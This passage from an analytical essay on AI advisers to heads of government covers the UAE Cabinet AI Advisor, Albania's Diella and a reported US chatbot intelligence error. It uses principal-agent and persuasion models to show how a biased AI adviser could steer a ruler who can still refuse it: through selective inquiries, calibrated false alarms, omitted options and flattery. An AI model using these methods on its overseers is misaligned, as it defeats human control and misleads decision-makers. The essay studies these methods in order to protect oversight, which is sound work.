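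The same system may also advise on a proposal twice. According to the announcement, the Cabinet AI Advisor works for both the Cabinet and the renamed ministerial council, which screens proposals before the Cabinet sees them. The two bodies could once check each other's judgement to some extent. If both start from the same analysis, the Cabinet is more likely to miss an error that the council missed.

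It's unclear what happened to the system that was due to join the Cabinet in January. The September announcement presents the Cabinet AI Advisor as newly launched and does not mention the earlier system. The Advisor may have replaced that system or developed from it, or the January plan may have been mostly a statement of intent.

State media have published some cautions about the new system. In *Emirati experts* (2026), an article by the state news agency WAM, Mohammed Alketbi, a specialist from a government training programme, stressed that the system would not replace ministers' judgement or accountability. Sultan AlRaeesi, from the same programme, wanted clear rules on transparency, validation and accountability to accompany AI's growing role. He said this nine days after the system's launch, which suggests that such rules were either unfinished or unpublished.

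The government widened the plan on 25 November 2026, when the Cabinet approved a strategy for agentic AI and a shared platform called FedAI, on which federal bodies will build and run their systems. According to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), the government wants to train 80,000 employees, at least halve the time it takes to carry out operations and develop strategies, and improve the quality and accuracy of its output by 90 percent. The last target seems hard to measure. At least 90 percent of the AI models and systems are to run on secure government infrastructure, which should make it harder for a foreign company to monitor what ministers ask or cut off their access. Running the models there would not remove any biases they already had.

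The incentives around the system may be a bigger worry than the technology. Sheikh Mohammed wrote in April that the government would measure performance by "speed of adoption, quality of implementation and mastery of AI", according to The National. An official whose career depends on adopting AI quickly has a reason to keep quiet when it gives bad advice. The prime minister could then fail to learn how well the system works, even if its reports on other matters are accurate.

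### Machines that decide, at least in name

Sheikh Mohammed's April post went beyond advice, saying that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time". At the September meeting, the Cabinet also approved a system for issuing its decisions, supported by agentic AI and the Cabinet AI Advisor, to prevent interruptions and speed up decision-making. The software might only draft and circulate what ministers have already agreed. It might instead send out routine decisions between meetings after a minister has glanced at them, or without even that, leaving ministers with authority over decisions they had barely seen. The announcement promises "a governed framework" but does not describe it, so the ministers' role is unclear.

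Albania went further in name in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as a minister that would take over public tenders and free them from corruption. Diella, which has the face of a woman in traditional dress, already helped citizens get documents from a government website. The president's decree on the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so Diella's powers were legally his. It is unclear whether Diella has decided any tender by itself.

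Most of this was publicity, though the plan behind it was serious. A system that scores bids could make bribery harder because a bidder can't bribe the system itself, but he might try to influence the people who write its criteria or maintain its software. Diella also reverses the situation on Capri, since the machine has the title while the prime minister appears to have kept control.

Bulgaria's council of AI advisers is more for show. At Webit 2026, a technology conference in Sofia, the innovation minister, Ivan Vassilev, asked a humanoid robot called Robert to become his adviser. Robert said it would be delighted and that his leadership made his position "more important than ever". BNT News' *Ivan Vasilev hired an advisor who never sleeps and never lobbies* reports that Robert is the first member of an informal council made up entirely of AI systems, and that the ministry will invite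 others. The council can't make decisions or replace anyone, and Vassilev promised to always set the direction himself.

The ministry's reason for the council is that it wants advisers free of fatigue, political interests and institutional bias. AI systems don't get tired, but the companies that make them have interests, and a model can acquire a slant from its training without anyone lobbying for it. The first piece of advice that the robot, Robert, gave the minister was a compliment. Someone probably scripted it for the stage, but a sycophantic model would also flatter the minister.

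### Exposure without proof of capture

There is no reliable public account of how Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin uses AI, but that is only weak evidence that they don't. Trump's session with Grok took about ten months to become public, even though American officials often talk to reporters. An official in Beijing or Moscow who described such a meeting would risk far more. The known cases therefore come mostly from governments that leak or publicize their use of AI, and may not include the leaders who depend on it most.

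Among the known cases, the UAE's Cabinet is the most exposed to capture, because one system is supposed to analyse every matter before the Cabinet and recommend what to do. Kristersson is much less exposed, since he decides when to ask and hears from many other people. Trump falls in between. He has had only one known long conversation with a chatbot, but he reportedly left it impressed, and a leader who trusts a chatbot may stop asking other people the same question.

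None of these cases demonstrates capture. The working test requires a series of decisions and a record of what the adviser knew. The Trump case consists of one question and a second-hand summary of the answer. The UAE may soon have hundreds of decisions to examine, but its government has not published the AI's recommendations, so outsiders cannot compare them with what the Cabinet did.

Leaders' satisfaction with their AI advisers doesn't show whether they have been captured. A leader would probably be pleased with a good adviser, but also with one who had captured him, as Tiberius was with Sejanus for years. For now, the more likely explanation in every case is that these systems save time and make their users look modern. The UAE's ministers could find out more than any outsider by comparing the system's recommendations with the full proposals behind them, but only while they still have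 officials who read those proposals.

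## How decisions pass to the better-informed adviser

A minister who gets an AI recommendation on every agenda item must decide how much of each full proposal to read. If the recommendations are usually good, most of that reading will seem like a waste of time. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) models this choice for bosses and their subordinates. In their model, a boss who has the right to decide may still approve whatever a better-informed subordinate proposes, which gives the subordinate what they call "real authority".

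### The ruler's choice and the adviser's

When the model is applied to a ruler, he faces several options that look the same until someone studies them. At least one is so bad that he would rather do nothing than pick blindly. If he puts in effort, he learns with probability E which option is best for him. His adviser, which may be a ministry or an AI system, learns with probability e which option is best for it. Each extra bit of effort is harder to make than the last.

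A ruler who has learned the answer picks his favourite option, whatever the adviser proposes. If only the adviser has learned the answer, he approves its proposal, which suits him with probability α, the congruence between them. If neither has, nothing happens. Counting the right option as worth 1, the ruler can expect

E + (1 − E)eα − the cost of his effort.

The adviser can expect

Eβ + (1 − E)e − the cost of its effort,

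where β is the probability that the ruler's favourite option also suits the adviser. The adviser's work pays off only when the ruler hasn't learned the answer, because otherwise he ignores its proposal.

A ruler puts less effort into his own search for options when his adviser is more diligent. His search helps him only when the adviser would have found nothing or proposed something that doesn't suit him. If the adviser finds him a suitable option three times in four, a successful search of his own improves the outcome only one time in four. When he searches less, he also overrules the adviser less often, which gives it more reason to work.

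### A worked example

Suppose the right option is worth 1 to each side and both α and β are 0.8. The ruler's effort costs E² and the adviser's costs ke²/2, so a lower k means that the adviser can learn more cheaply. Each side adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. The ruler reaches that point when 1 − 0.8e = 2E, and the adviser when 1 − E = ke. Solving the two equations together gives these results:

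| | Learning is costly for the adviser (k = 2) | Learning is cheap for the adviser (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler learns the answer (E) | 0.375 | 0.17 |
| Adviser learns the answer (e) | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| Adviser's share of informed decisions | 34% | 81% |
| Ruler's payoff if α is 0.8, as he believes | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Ruler's payoff if α is really 0 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

Lowering k from 2 to 1 represents the arrival of an adviser that can read every cable with little effort. The ruler can still reject any proposal, but the adviser now settles 81 percent of the decisions in which at least one side knows the answer.

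If the ruler is right about α, he gets the outcome he wants in about 72 decisions out of 100, up from 53, so he hasn't been careless. But the adviser also gets its way at his expense more often. By the working test, he has lost control of about 14 decisions out of 100, up from 4. He is better off only because the adviser's goals mostly match his.

Following an adviser with worse judgement can even be rational. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) gives a formula for when a person should accept an AI system's advice rather than work out the answer. If a correct decision scores 1, a wrong one scores −1 and the effort of thinking subtracts 0.2, the person should accept advice that is up to ten percentage points less accurate than their own judgement.

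### If the ruler is wrong about his adviser

The last row of the table shows a ruler who believes α is 0.8 when it is really 0. If he had known, he would have relied on his own study, learned the answer half the time and expected a payoff of 0.25. His mistake reduces his payoff very little when the adviser seldom learns anything, but by nearly half when it usually does.

These losses are mild because a bad proposal in the basic model gives the ruler nothing, rather than harming him. Aghion and Tirole mention that if α is strongly negative, the agent could impose very bad decisions. If every proposal left the ruler worse off by 1, his payoff would be 0.04 with k = 2 and −0.56 with k = 1. A more capable adviser would then do him serious harm, even though he behaves exactly as he did when it benefited him.

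A modest error about α, however, does little damage. If bad proposals gain the ruler nothing but do him no harm, a ruler who believes α is 0.8 still benefits from easier learning as long as the true figure is above about 0.19. He would also soon discover a large error if he recorded how often the adviser's proposal matched his own choice in decisions where both of them learned the answer. With k = 1, both learn it in about 14 decisions out of 100. The proposal should match his choice in about 11 of those if α is 0.8, and in none if α is 0.

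A ruler can judge an adviser by its record only if the decisions he studies are like the ones he doesn't. An AI adviser might be reliable on the economy, which he follows closely, and poor on water law, which he never reads about. He also gets fewer chances to compare as his trust grows. If the adviser always learns the answer, the ruler sets E at (1 − α)/2, so a ruler who believes α is 1 never checks and cannot discover it if he is wrong. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) adds that a vastly more capable AI system might understand its principal far better than the principal understands it, which would make α even harder to judge.

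The adviser may also stop helping the ruler learn. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate gains from a better-informed boss only if β is greater than e. In the example, β is 0.8, so the adviser wants an informed ruler when e is 0.31 but is slightly better off keeping the ruler ignorant when e is 0.83.

An uninformed ruler still has some power. Aghion and Tirole point out that if some options would harm him, he can refuse to approve anything until the adviser rules those options out. This works only if the ruler can verify the adviser's evidence himself.

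### How well an AI system fits the model

A language model doesn't work less hard when a ruler keeps overruling it. How likely it is to be well informed depends on its developers, the documents it can read and how much computing power the government pays for. The formal model's account of the adviser therefore fits AI poorly. Its account of the ruler still fits, because he will check less carefully when he expects an adviser to be well informed, whatever the reason.

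A boss who checks everything discourages his staff. Aghion and Tirole found that the best-run organisation therefore always overloads its boss a little, which keeps him from meddling. A ruler who relies on AI has an advantage here, because he can check the system as often as he likes without discouraging it. But he may still discourage the officials who write competing analyses, if they see that he usually follows the AI's advice.

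α can also be below 1 without any motive on the adviser's side, as with a drafting system that learns to leave out the options ministers usually send back. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds another cause, which is that an AI agent may act on sources that the principal never sees and would have rejected.

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, argued that each standard assumption of principal-agent theory can apply to governments that use AI. In their account, the assumption that the principal sets the terms fits least well. A government often has to take what a vendor offers, and may find the arrangement hard to reverse once its own experts have gone. In their survey experiment in the United Kingdom, descriptions of efficient government AI raised people's trust but lowered their sense of control. The experiment measured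 only how citizens feel, and a ruler who gets faster answers may feel more in control while having less control.

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, calls the vendor's role "stacked delegation", because the user delegates to a system whose limits the vendor has set. Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, tested models on 20 business decisions with two options each. He compared versions of Meta's Llama before and after the training that vendors use to instil values such as safety and honesty. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it good reason to. Some of that rigidity is deliberate and useful because it prevents harmful recommendations. But a minister whose priorities differ from the vendor's may not be able to raise α by rewording his instructions.

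Aghion and Tirole's basic model also treats each decision separately, so the ruler chooses each time how much effort to put into gathering information. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) instead lets reliance build up with use. If each round of advice closes a tenth of the gap between current and complete reliance, and nothing reverses it, someone who starts with no reliance follows the advice 65 percent of the time after ten rounds. They can still ignore it each time, but do so less and less often. Oberman calls this part of the model "deliberately a caricature", and it shows what could happen rather than how quickly real people change.

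### Too many decisions at once

A real ruler must divide his attention among many advisers. Aghion and Tirole extend their model to a boss with several subordinates, where the burden on the boss depends on his total effort across all of them. Suppose the ruler in the example has ten ministries, each with its own decision. Even with k = 2, he learns the answer in only about 3 percent of decisions, and the ministries settle about 94 percent of those in which somebody knows it. With k = 1, their share rises to 99 percent.

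In this example, overload moves more decisions away from the ruler than easier learning does. Rulers had lost most decisions to their staff long before AI, and Aghion and Tirole remark that a president "really controls only a small number" of those his executive branch makes. AI may matter more for who makes these decisions than for how many the ruler loses. Ten ministries have different aims, and the ruler can learn from their frequent quarrels. If all ten draft their proposals with the same system, the decisions they settle may all be biased in the same direction.

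AI could also give a ruler back some control. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, suggest that AI agents may be perfectly obedient to the president, whereas civil servants have motives and values of their own. In the model, this replaces many advisers of uncertain congruence with one whose α is close to 1. DiNapoli (2026) reports that Rozenshtein argued in an earlier article that practical limits have always constrained presidents more than the constitution has. If so, removing those limits could strengthen a president considerably. The argument is sound if the agents really are obedient, but a ruler who mistakenly believes they are will check them just as little.

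Learning could also become easier for the ruler. If it becomes half as hard for him in the single-decision example while e stays at 0.83, E doubles to 0.33 and the adviser's share of informed decisions falls from 81 to about 63 percent. This requires him to learn from a source independent of the adviser. If he asks the adviser to explain its recommendation, he may understand it better without learning whether another option would have suited him more.

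Rulers leave most checking to their staff, whose incentives differ from theirs. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how carefully to check the result. In the paper's illustrative example, the worker succeeds 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent. Handing over the task without checking lowers the worker's expected benefits by 1.4, so he gains if it saves him more than that. The institution loses 2.6 and saves at most 1.5, so it is worse off. The worker bears less of the loss from failure than his employer does, so he can make this choice without being lazy or fooled by the AI.

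In this model, a small difference in how well two officials spot AI errors may lead one to do all the work himself and the other to delegate all of it. A ruler might therefore see no gradual decline in checking to warn him.

### Decisions a ruler keeps for himself

Rulers will neglect important decisions less than minor ones, because in the model the ruler's gain from study grows with his stake in the decision. If e stays at 0.83 and a decision becomes three times as important to him, E rises from 0.17 to 0.5. Aghion and Tirole also expect patient bosses to build a reputation for stepping in only on important matters, because this gives subordinates a reason to work on the rest.

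Interviews with people who use AI agents suggest the same. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants checked the AI's output less when the stakes were low, when time was short or when they were confident in the AI. One said he would not use its output directly for high-value tasks. Some had also become less careful without noticing, and one realised this only after an AI system cited an article that did not exist.

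A ruler will therefore probably keep studying questions of war, his succession and threats to his survival, which seriously limits what an adviser can gain from his inattention. This limit is weakest when an important decision is also urgent. Aghion and Tirole show that a boss with little time makes only a cursory check, and that one who trusts the proposal enough approves it without checking. A president with ten minutes to respond to a missile warning may have to rely on the adviser for the most important decision of his life.

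The ruler also has to know which decisions are important, and may depend on the adviser for that. Niu gives an example from Tang dynasty China. After the An Lushan rebellion in the eighth century, the emperors used palace eunuchs to get orders to their generals quickly, because the regular bureaucracy was slow. The eunuchs began as messengers but gradually gained the power to prioritize reports to the throne, and so to influence which problems the emperor treated as urgent.

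## How an adviser steers a ruler who can refuse its advice

A ruler who has no time to study a question can still allow for what his adviser wants. If the army always asks for too many soldiers, he can cut its figure. The ruler in Aghion and Tirole's basic model never does this, because he either knows the answer himself or approves the proposal as it stands. Other economists have studied a more suspicious ruler, who knows which way his adviser is biased, reasons without mistakes and may refuse anything. An adviser can steer even this ruler, and how far depends on whether it only gives advice, decides for him, chooses what to investigate or draws up the list of options.

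### Asking how many troops to send

Suppose a province revolts, and putting the revolt down will take between 0 and 100,000 troops, with every number equally likely. Only the adviser knows the number. The ruler wants to send exactly that many, and the adviser wants him to send 5,000 more. For both of them, being twice as far from the number they want is four times as bad. The adviser can say anything without penalty, and the ruler can't check it. Economists call this cheap talk, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the classic model of it.

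If the ruler believed the adviser's figure, the adviser would add 5,000 to it. The ruler would see this coming and subtract 5,000, so the adviser would add 10,000, and so on. No exact figure is credible. Rough statements can be, however. Crawford and Sobel showed that the adviser reveals, in effect, only which of several intervals the true number lies in. In this example there are at most three:

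| Adviser's report | Troops needed | Troops the ruler sends |
|---|---|---|
| Small revolt | 0 to 13,300 | 6,700 |
| Medium revolt | 13,300 to 46,700 | 30,000 |
| Large revolt | 46,700 to 100,000 | 73,300 |

The ruler sends the midpoint of the reported interval because that is his best guess of the troops needed. Suppose the revolt needs 10,000 troops and the adviser prefers to send 15,000. If the adviser reports a small revolt, the ruler sends 8,300 fewer than it prefers. If it exaggerates and reports a medium one, he sends 15,000 more than it prefers. The adviser therefore tells the truth, because exaggerating would take the ruler further from its preferred number.

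The cut-offs fall where either report would serve the adviser equally well. When the revolt needs 13,300 troops, the adviser's target is 18,300, which is about 11,700 away from both 6,700 and 30,000, the numbers the ruler would send after the two reports. For this to hold at every cut-off, each interval must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 20,000 troops. Four intervals would need at least 0 + 20,000 + 40,000 + 60,000 = 120,000 troops, but the range is only 100,000, so the adviser can't have a fourth report.

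On a scale from 0 to 1, the bias in this example is 0.05 and the cut-offs are about 0.13 and 0.47. With a bias of 0.25, each interval would have to be longer than the last by the whole length of the scale, so two intervals could not fit and the adviser would convey nothing. Under the rule in *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025), the adviser can use four different reports only if the bias is below about 0.042, three only if it is below 0.083, and two only if it is below 0.25.

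The ruler's suspicion does stop the adviser from raising the average number of troops he sends. That average is 50,000, which is also what revolts need on average, though the adviser still influences how many he sends to each one. The suspicion also leaves the ruler less informed, which is worse for both of them. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT slides on cheap talk, points out that both sides prefer more informative reports in this kind of example. They may not get even the three reports, because it is always also possible that the adviser's reports carry no information and the ruler ignores them.

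The ruler also has to know how large the bias is. Suppose he thinks it is 5,000 troops when it is 35,000. The adviser will never report a small revolt and will call 83 percent of revolts large. The ruler will send about 66,000 troops on average when 50,000 would do.

He could detect this over many revolts, even without learning what any of them had needed, because an adviser with the bias he expects would call only 53 percent of them large. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (2026) analyses repeated talk similarly, as if the adviser could choose when to make each report but not how often. A lasting relationship may allow a better bargain. In *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025), a ruler and adviser who care enough about the future can settle on a compromise in which the ruler acts on the truth and adds no more than half the adviser's bias, or 2,500 troops here. This works only if the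 adviser cares about losing the ruler's trust later, and an adviser could still build up trust in order to exploit it once.

Proof helps a ruler more than experience does. An adviser that wants more troops will prove that a revolt is large whenever it is, so a ruler who gets no proof will assume that the revolt isn't large. The adviser then gains by proving that a medium revolt is medium. The same reasoning applies to smaller and smaller revolts, until silence can only mean that hardly any troops are needed. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, traces models in which people can withhold facts but not lie about them to work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981. A ruler who can check an adviser's documents can thus get the whole truth from it, even if it is biased, by taking its silence to mean whatever it least wants him to believe.

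Current language models reveal more than the theory predicts. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) put eight of them in the adviser's role on a scale from 0 to 1, with biases of up to 0.12. Excluding one that often broke the required format, the models conveyed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as the theory allows. They usually gave the true number plus their bias. Instructing them to be honest rather than to maximise their own payoff made hardly any difference.

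A ruler who takes such a model's number at face value makes exactly the decision the bias favors, but one who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the truth. The experiment is also a poor guide to how a model would behave if it had more to gain from being vague. The ruler was played by a statistical program that had already learned how each model talked, so vagueness would only have lowered the models' scores. Some of the newer models were able to be vague, since they could state the theory's exact intervals once the researchers told them how many there should be.

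### Letting the adviser decide

The ruler can avoid this loss of information by letting the adviser decide. If he hears the advice and then decides himself, his average squared error on the scale from 0 to 1 is about 0.016, which corresponds to a typical error of about 12,600 troops. If the adviser decides, it sends 5,000 too many troops every time, so the average squared error is 0.05 squared, or 0.0025.

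This comparison comes from Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*. Foerster and Habermacher describe the choice as one between losing information, which happens when a biased adviser talks, and losing control, which happens when it decides. The same calculation for other biases gives:

| Adviser's bias | Credible reports | Ruler's loss if he listens and decides | Ruler's loss if the adviser decides |
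|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.035 | 0.014 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 0.35 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.123 |

The ruler does better by handing over the decision than by keeping it until the adviser's bias reaches about 0.29. At a bias of 0.25, the adviser can't tell him anything he would believe, but he still does better to let it act on what it knows.

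To benefit from delegating, the ruler has to give up the power to change the adviser's decisions. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) notes that when the choice lies on a sliding scale, any disagreement makes the principal want to override the recommendation. If the adviser expects the ruler to trim 5,000 troops from its order, it will pad the order, and communication is again limited to three rough reports. Dessein found that keeping even a veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This is probably because an adviser who fears a veto shapes its proposals to avoid one, so they follow the facts less closely.

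A perfectly rational ruler might therefore let an AI system's orders go out without his review. If the system's bias is small, the outcomes will be closer to his aims than if he decided for himself, so he won't have lost much effective control. Getting closer to his aims is a better argument for automating decisions than speed, which governments usually cite.

The argument is much weaker if the ruler doesn't know the adviser's bias. The ruler who thinks it is 0.05 when it is really 0.35 loses about 0.075 if he listens and then decides himself, because the adviser can only push him between the few orders he is prepared to give. If he has handed over the decision, he loses 0.123, which is more than he would lose by ignoring the adviser. A government can estimate an army's bias from decades of budget requests, but it has no such history for a newly released AI model.

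Dessein also identified cases in which the person in charge does best to give the decision to an intermediary. A ruler might choose a minister whose aims lie between the ruler's and the adviser's. The minister can get more precise reports from the adviser than the ruler could, and won't favor the adviser's aims as much as the adviser would like.

### Choosing what to investigate

Many of a ruler's biggest decisions are yes or no. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who knows this. The same numbers can be applied to a ruler considering a pre-emptive strike. Suppose a strike is justified in 30 percent of crises, because the enemy is about to attack. The ruler and the adviser both know this percentage, but neither knows whether a strike is justified in the current crisis. The adviser always wants a strike, but the ruler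 orders one only if he is at least 50 percent sure that it is justified.

If nobody investigates, the ruler never strikes. If the adviser runs an inquiry that shows for certain whether an attack is coming, he strikes in 30 crises out of 100. The adviser can get him to strike more often with an inquiry that always raises the alarm before a real attack but also raises it in some harmless crises. For example, the inquiry could count every large troop movement near the border as preparation for war, which would catch all the real attacks and many ordinary exercises.

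Let q be the share of harmless crises that set off an alarm. Out of 100 crises, there are 30 real alarms and 70q false ones. When the ruler hears an alarm, the chance that the strike is justified is

30 / (30 + 70q).

The ruler strikes only if the chance that an alarm is real is at least one half, so 70q can't be more than 30, and q can't be more than 3/7. The adviser picks exactly 3/7, which gives 30 false alarms as well as the 30 real ones, and the ruler orders a strike in 60 of the 100 crises. The adviser has no reason to stay silent about a real attack, because each real alarm leads to a strike and lets the adviser raise one more false alarm that the ruler will believe.

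Half of these strikes are unjustified, and the ruler knows it. He also knows that the adviser chose the inquiry to get as many strikes as possible. He goes along anyway because, each time he hears an alarm, striking is as good a bet as holding back. (A slightly lower false-alarm rate would make it the better bet.)

The ruler gains nothing from the advice. He decides correctly in the 30 crises with a real attack and the 40 harmless ones with no alarm, 70 in all. He would also have been right 70 times if he had ignored the adviser and never struck. Following the advice replaces 30 missed attacks with 30 unjustified strikes, and he considers the two errors equally bad.

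The ruler's beliefs are still right on average. He is 50 percent sure of a threat in 60 crises and certain there is none in the other 40, which averages to the correct 30 percent. In the troop example, the adviser could not push up the ruler's orders because each order followed the ruler's best guess, and those guesses were right on average. A yes-or-no decision gives the adviser more room to steer him, because the adviser gets the same result whether the ruler is barely convinced or certain.

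The working test for capture misses this kind of steering, because the ruler already has all the evidence the adviser has. The adviser has deliberately avoided finding out more. The test should therefore also count inquiries that the adviser could have run but chose not to.

The adviser's success depends on commitment, meaning that the ruler can rely on it to run the inquiry it announced and report the result. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) uses the same 30 percent example to show what happens without commitment. If the prosecutor can say whatever he likes, the judge ignores him and always acquits. Similarly, an adviser that could raise the alarm whenever it wanted would do so in every crisis, so the ruler would ignore it and never strike. Commitment raises the number of strikes from zero to 60.

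Software may be able to commit to a way of reporting more convincingly than a person can. The ruler's staff can keep a fixed version of an AI system, run it again on the same intercepts and confirm that it raises the same alarms. Each successful check would make the alarms more persuasive, but it would test only the system's honesty, and an honest system can still steer the ruler by choosing what to investigate. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome stays the same even if the adviser may hide results, as long as the ruler can verify whatever it does report. To protect himself, the ruler needs a say in what the system investigates. The UAE Cabinet's list of approved sources is an example.

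No one has to work out the fraction 3/7, either. Suppose developers reward a warning system each time a leader acts on a warning. The system would get little reward if it raised too few alarms, but the leader would learn to ignore it if it raised too many. Training could therefore lead it to raise false alarms at close to the highest rate the leader will tolerate.

Commitment can also help the ruler. In the troop example, the ruler's bad guesses hurt the adviser too, so an adviser that could bind itself would choose to reveal the exact number, which would solve the ruler's problem. Kamenica and Gentzkow find something similar for a lobbyist who funds a study to influence a politician's choice on a sliding scale. The lobbyist does best with a study that reveals everything if their interests are close enough, and with no study if their interests are far apart.

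Even a weak outside source of information can improve the ruler's decisions. Suppose he has his own source that is right 60 percent of the time. An alarm that leaves him only 50 percent sure the threat is real is now risky for the adviser, because he will hold back if the source contradicts it. The adviser does best to cut its false alarms from 30 to 20, so that each alarm leaves him 60 percent sure and he strikes even if his source disagrees. He now makes the right decision in 80 crises out of 100. The source improves his decisions without ever overturning an alarm, because the adviser has to allow for it. A rival adviser could have the same effect if it didn't share the first one's errors.

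The adviser also needs to know the ruler well. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who doesn't know how likely the judge considers guilt before the trial. If the ruler believes that only 25 percent of crises are real, a false-alarm rate of 3/7 leaves him 44 percent sure after an alarm, and he never strikes. An adviser that is unsure of the ruler's views therefore has to raise fewer false alarms. An AI system that has processed years of his decisions and memos would have less need for this caution.

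### Leaving options out

Whoever writes the list of options can steer a ruler without any doubt about the facts. Suppose that after a border clash the ruler could accept a neighbour's offer of talks, blockade a port or do nothing. If he knew about all three, he would value them like this:

| Option | Value to the ruler | Value to the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Accept talks | 8 | 1 |
| Blockade the port | 5 | 9 |
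| Do nothing | 3 | 4 |

Given a choice between talks, a blockade and doing nothing, the ruler picks talks, which the adviser likes least. If the adviser leaves out talks, the ruler picks the blockade. The adviser can describe both remaining options with perfect accuracy, and the ruler is right to prefer the blockade to doing nothing. But he would have picked talks if he had seen that option, so by the working test he has lost control of this decision.

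The ruler can still refuse, but then he is left with doing nothing, which he likes even less. His fallback limits this kind of power. If the adviser's favourite option were an invasion worth 1 to the ruler, he would turn it down and do nothing. The adviser would then have to make doing nothing look worse, which requires changing his beliefs as well as the list of options it gives him.

Shortening a ruler's list of options doesn't necessarily hurt him. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) studies a proposer who doesn't know exactly what the other side will accept and offers it a set of options to choose from or veto. The proposer often does best by offering every option from some minimum up to their own favourite. In those cases, the vetoer does at least as well as if the two had talked and the proposer had then made a single proposal. In other cases, some vetoers do worse.

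An adviser can steer a ruler even by comparing options honestly. Wolitzky gives an example, due to Chakraborty and Harbaugh, of a seller with two goods who doesn't care which one the buyer takes. Similarly, suppose an adviser wants a ruler to approve one of two military operations and doesn't care which. The ruler would have no reason to believe the adviser if it said both were excellent, but he can believe it about which is better, because it gains nothing by lying about that. In the example, the comparison raises the chance that he approves an operation from one half to two thirds, and it leaves him better off too. However, he has learned only which operation to choose, and the adviser loses nothing by not telling him whether to launch one at all.

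Suspicion helps a ruler less when the adviser leaves out an option than when it withholds a number. The ruler in the troop example can assume the worst when the adviser proves nothing, because he knows that there is a number and roughly what it could be. He can also ask about talks if he knows that neighbours sometimes offer them, but he can't ask about an option that has never occurred to him. In most models in this literature, both sides know everything that might happen or be done. A participant in *Bayesian persuasion*, a LessWrong forum discussion prompted by worries about persuasive AI, expects that in most real cases it would be practically impossible even to define the set of possible states of the world.

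An AI system might help here because it can produce fifty responses to a border clash in a minute, including some that no general would think of. It will help much less if it also chooses which three the ruler sees.

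## How reports change on their way to the ruler

By the time a ruler sees a list of options, the information behind it has gone through several stages. People or machines collect raw data, such as intercepted calls and satellite images, and select the parts that seem to matter. They summarise those parts, draft reports and turn the reports into options. After the ruler decides, someone assesses the result, and that assessment affects the next decision. The US military now uses AI in most of these stages, and in spring 2026 it nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake.

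### The Chinese ship

During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

The US special operations headquarters for the Pacific, in Hawaii, had intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. A Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot about it. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, which retells CNN's account, the chatbot "fused together" public information and secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

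Officials treated it like any other report. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence and found that a chatbot had helped produce the report and had got the cargo wrong. They called off the boarding.

The chatbot made the error when it interpreted the manifest, but the report's formatting hid that the claim came from a chatbot. Someone reading an answer in a chat window can at least see that a machine wrote it. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like conventional intelligence. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* adds that military decision-makers usually treat such documents as reliable. That trust had some basis when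 an analyst had to work through the evidence to produce a standard report, but AI can now produce the same document without that work.

Checking the report against its source material exposed the error. Rereading the report or asking another chatbot whether it was well argued would not have helped. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* credits "more experienced analysts" with finding the error, while other retellings mention only officials. The check came very late. An order to board a Chinese ship probably gets unusually close scrutiny, so a less dramatic order based on an equally bad report might have gone through.

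Much about the case remains unclear. CNN relied on four unnamed people, and neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command answered its questions. CNN couldn't determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. The Indian Express says the analyst gave the chatbot both the public and the secret information, whereas Hindustan Times says the chatbot combined the two. If the chatbot searched the government's files itself, it also chose which evidence to use. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that nobody has disclosed what checks the report went through before it circulated.

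One source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war", though that is one person's judgement. People have made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran, and inspectors found none on board. But AI lets one analyst quickly turn a bad guess into a finished report. According to TechRadar, more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel used the department's AI platform in five months and entered tens of millions of prompts, so even a tiny error rate would leave many mistakes to catch. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that comparable errors had happened before.

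This was an honest error and not capture, since nobody steered the military towards the ship or gained from the error. It's unclear how high up the report went. But a misaligned system, or an intruder who had tampered with one, could get a false claim into a standard report in the same way.

### Collecting and selecting

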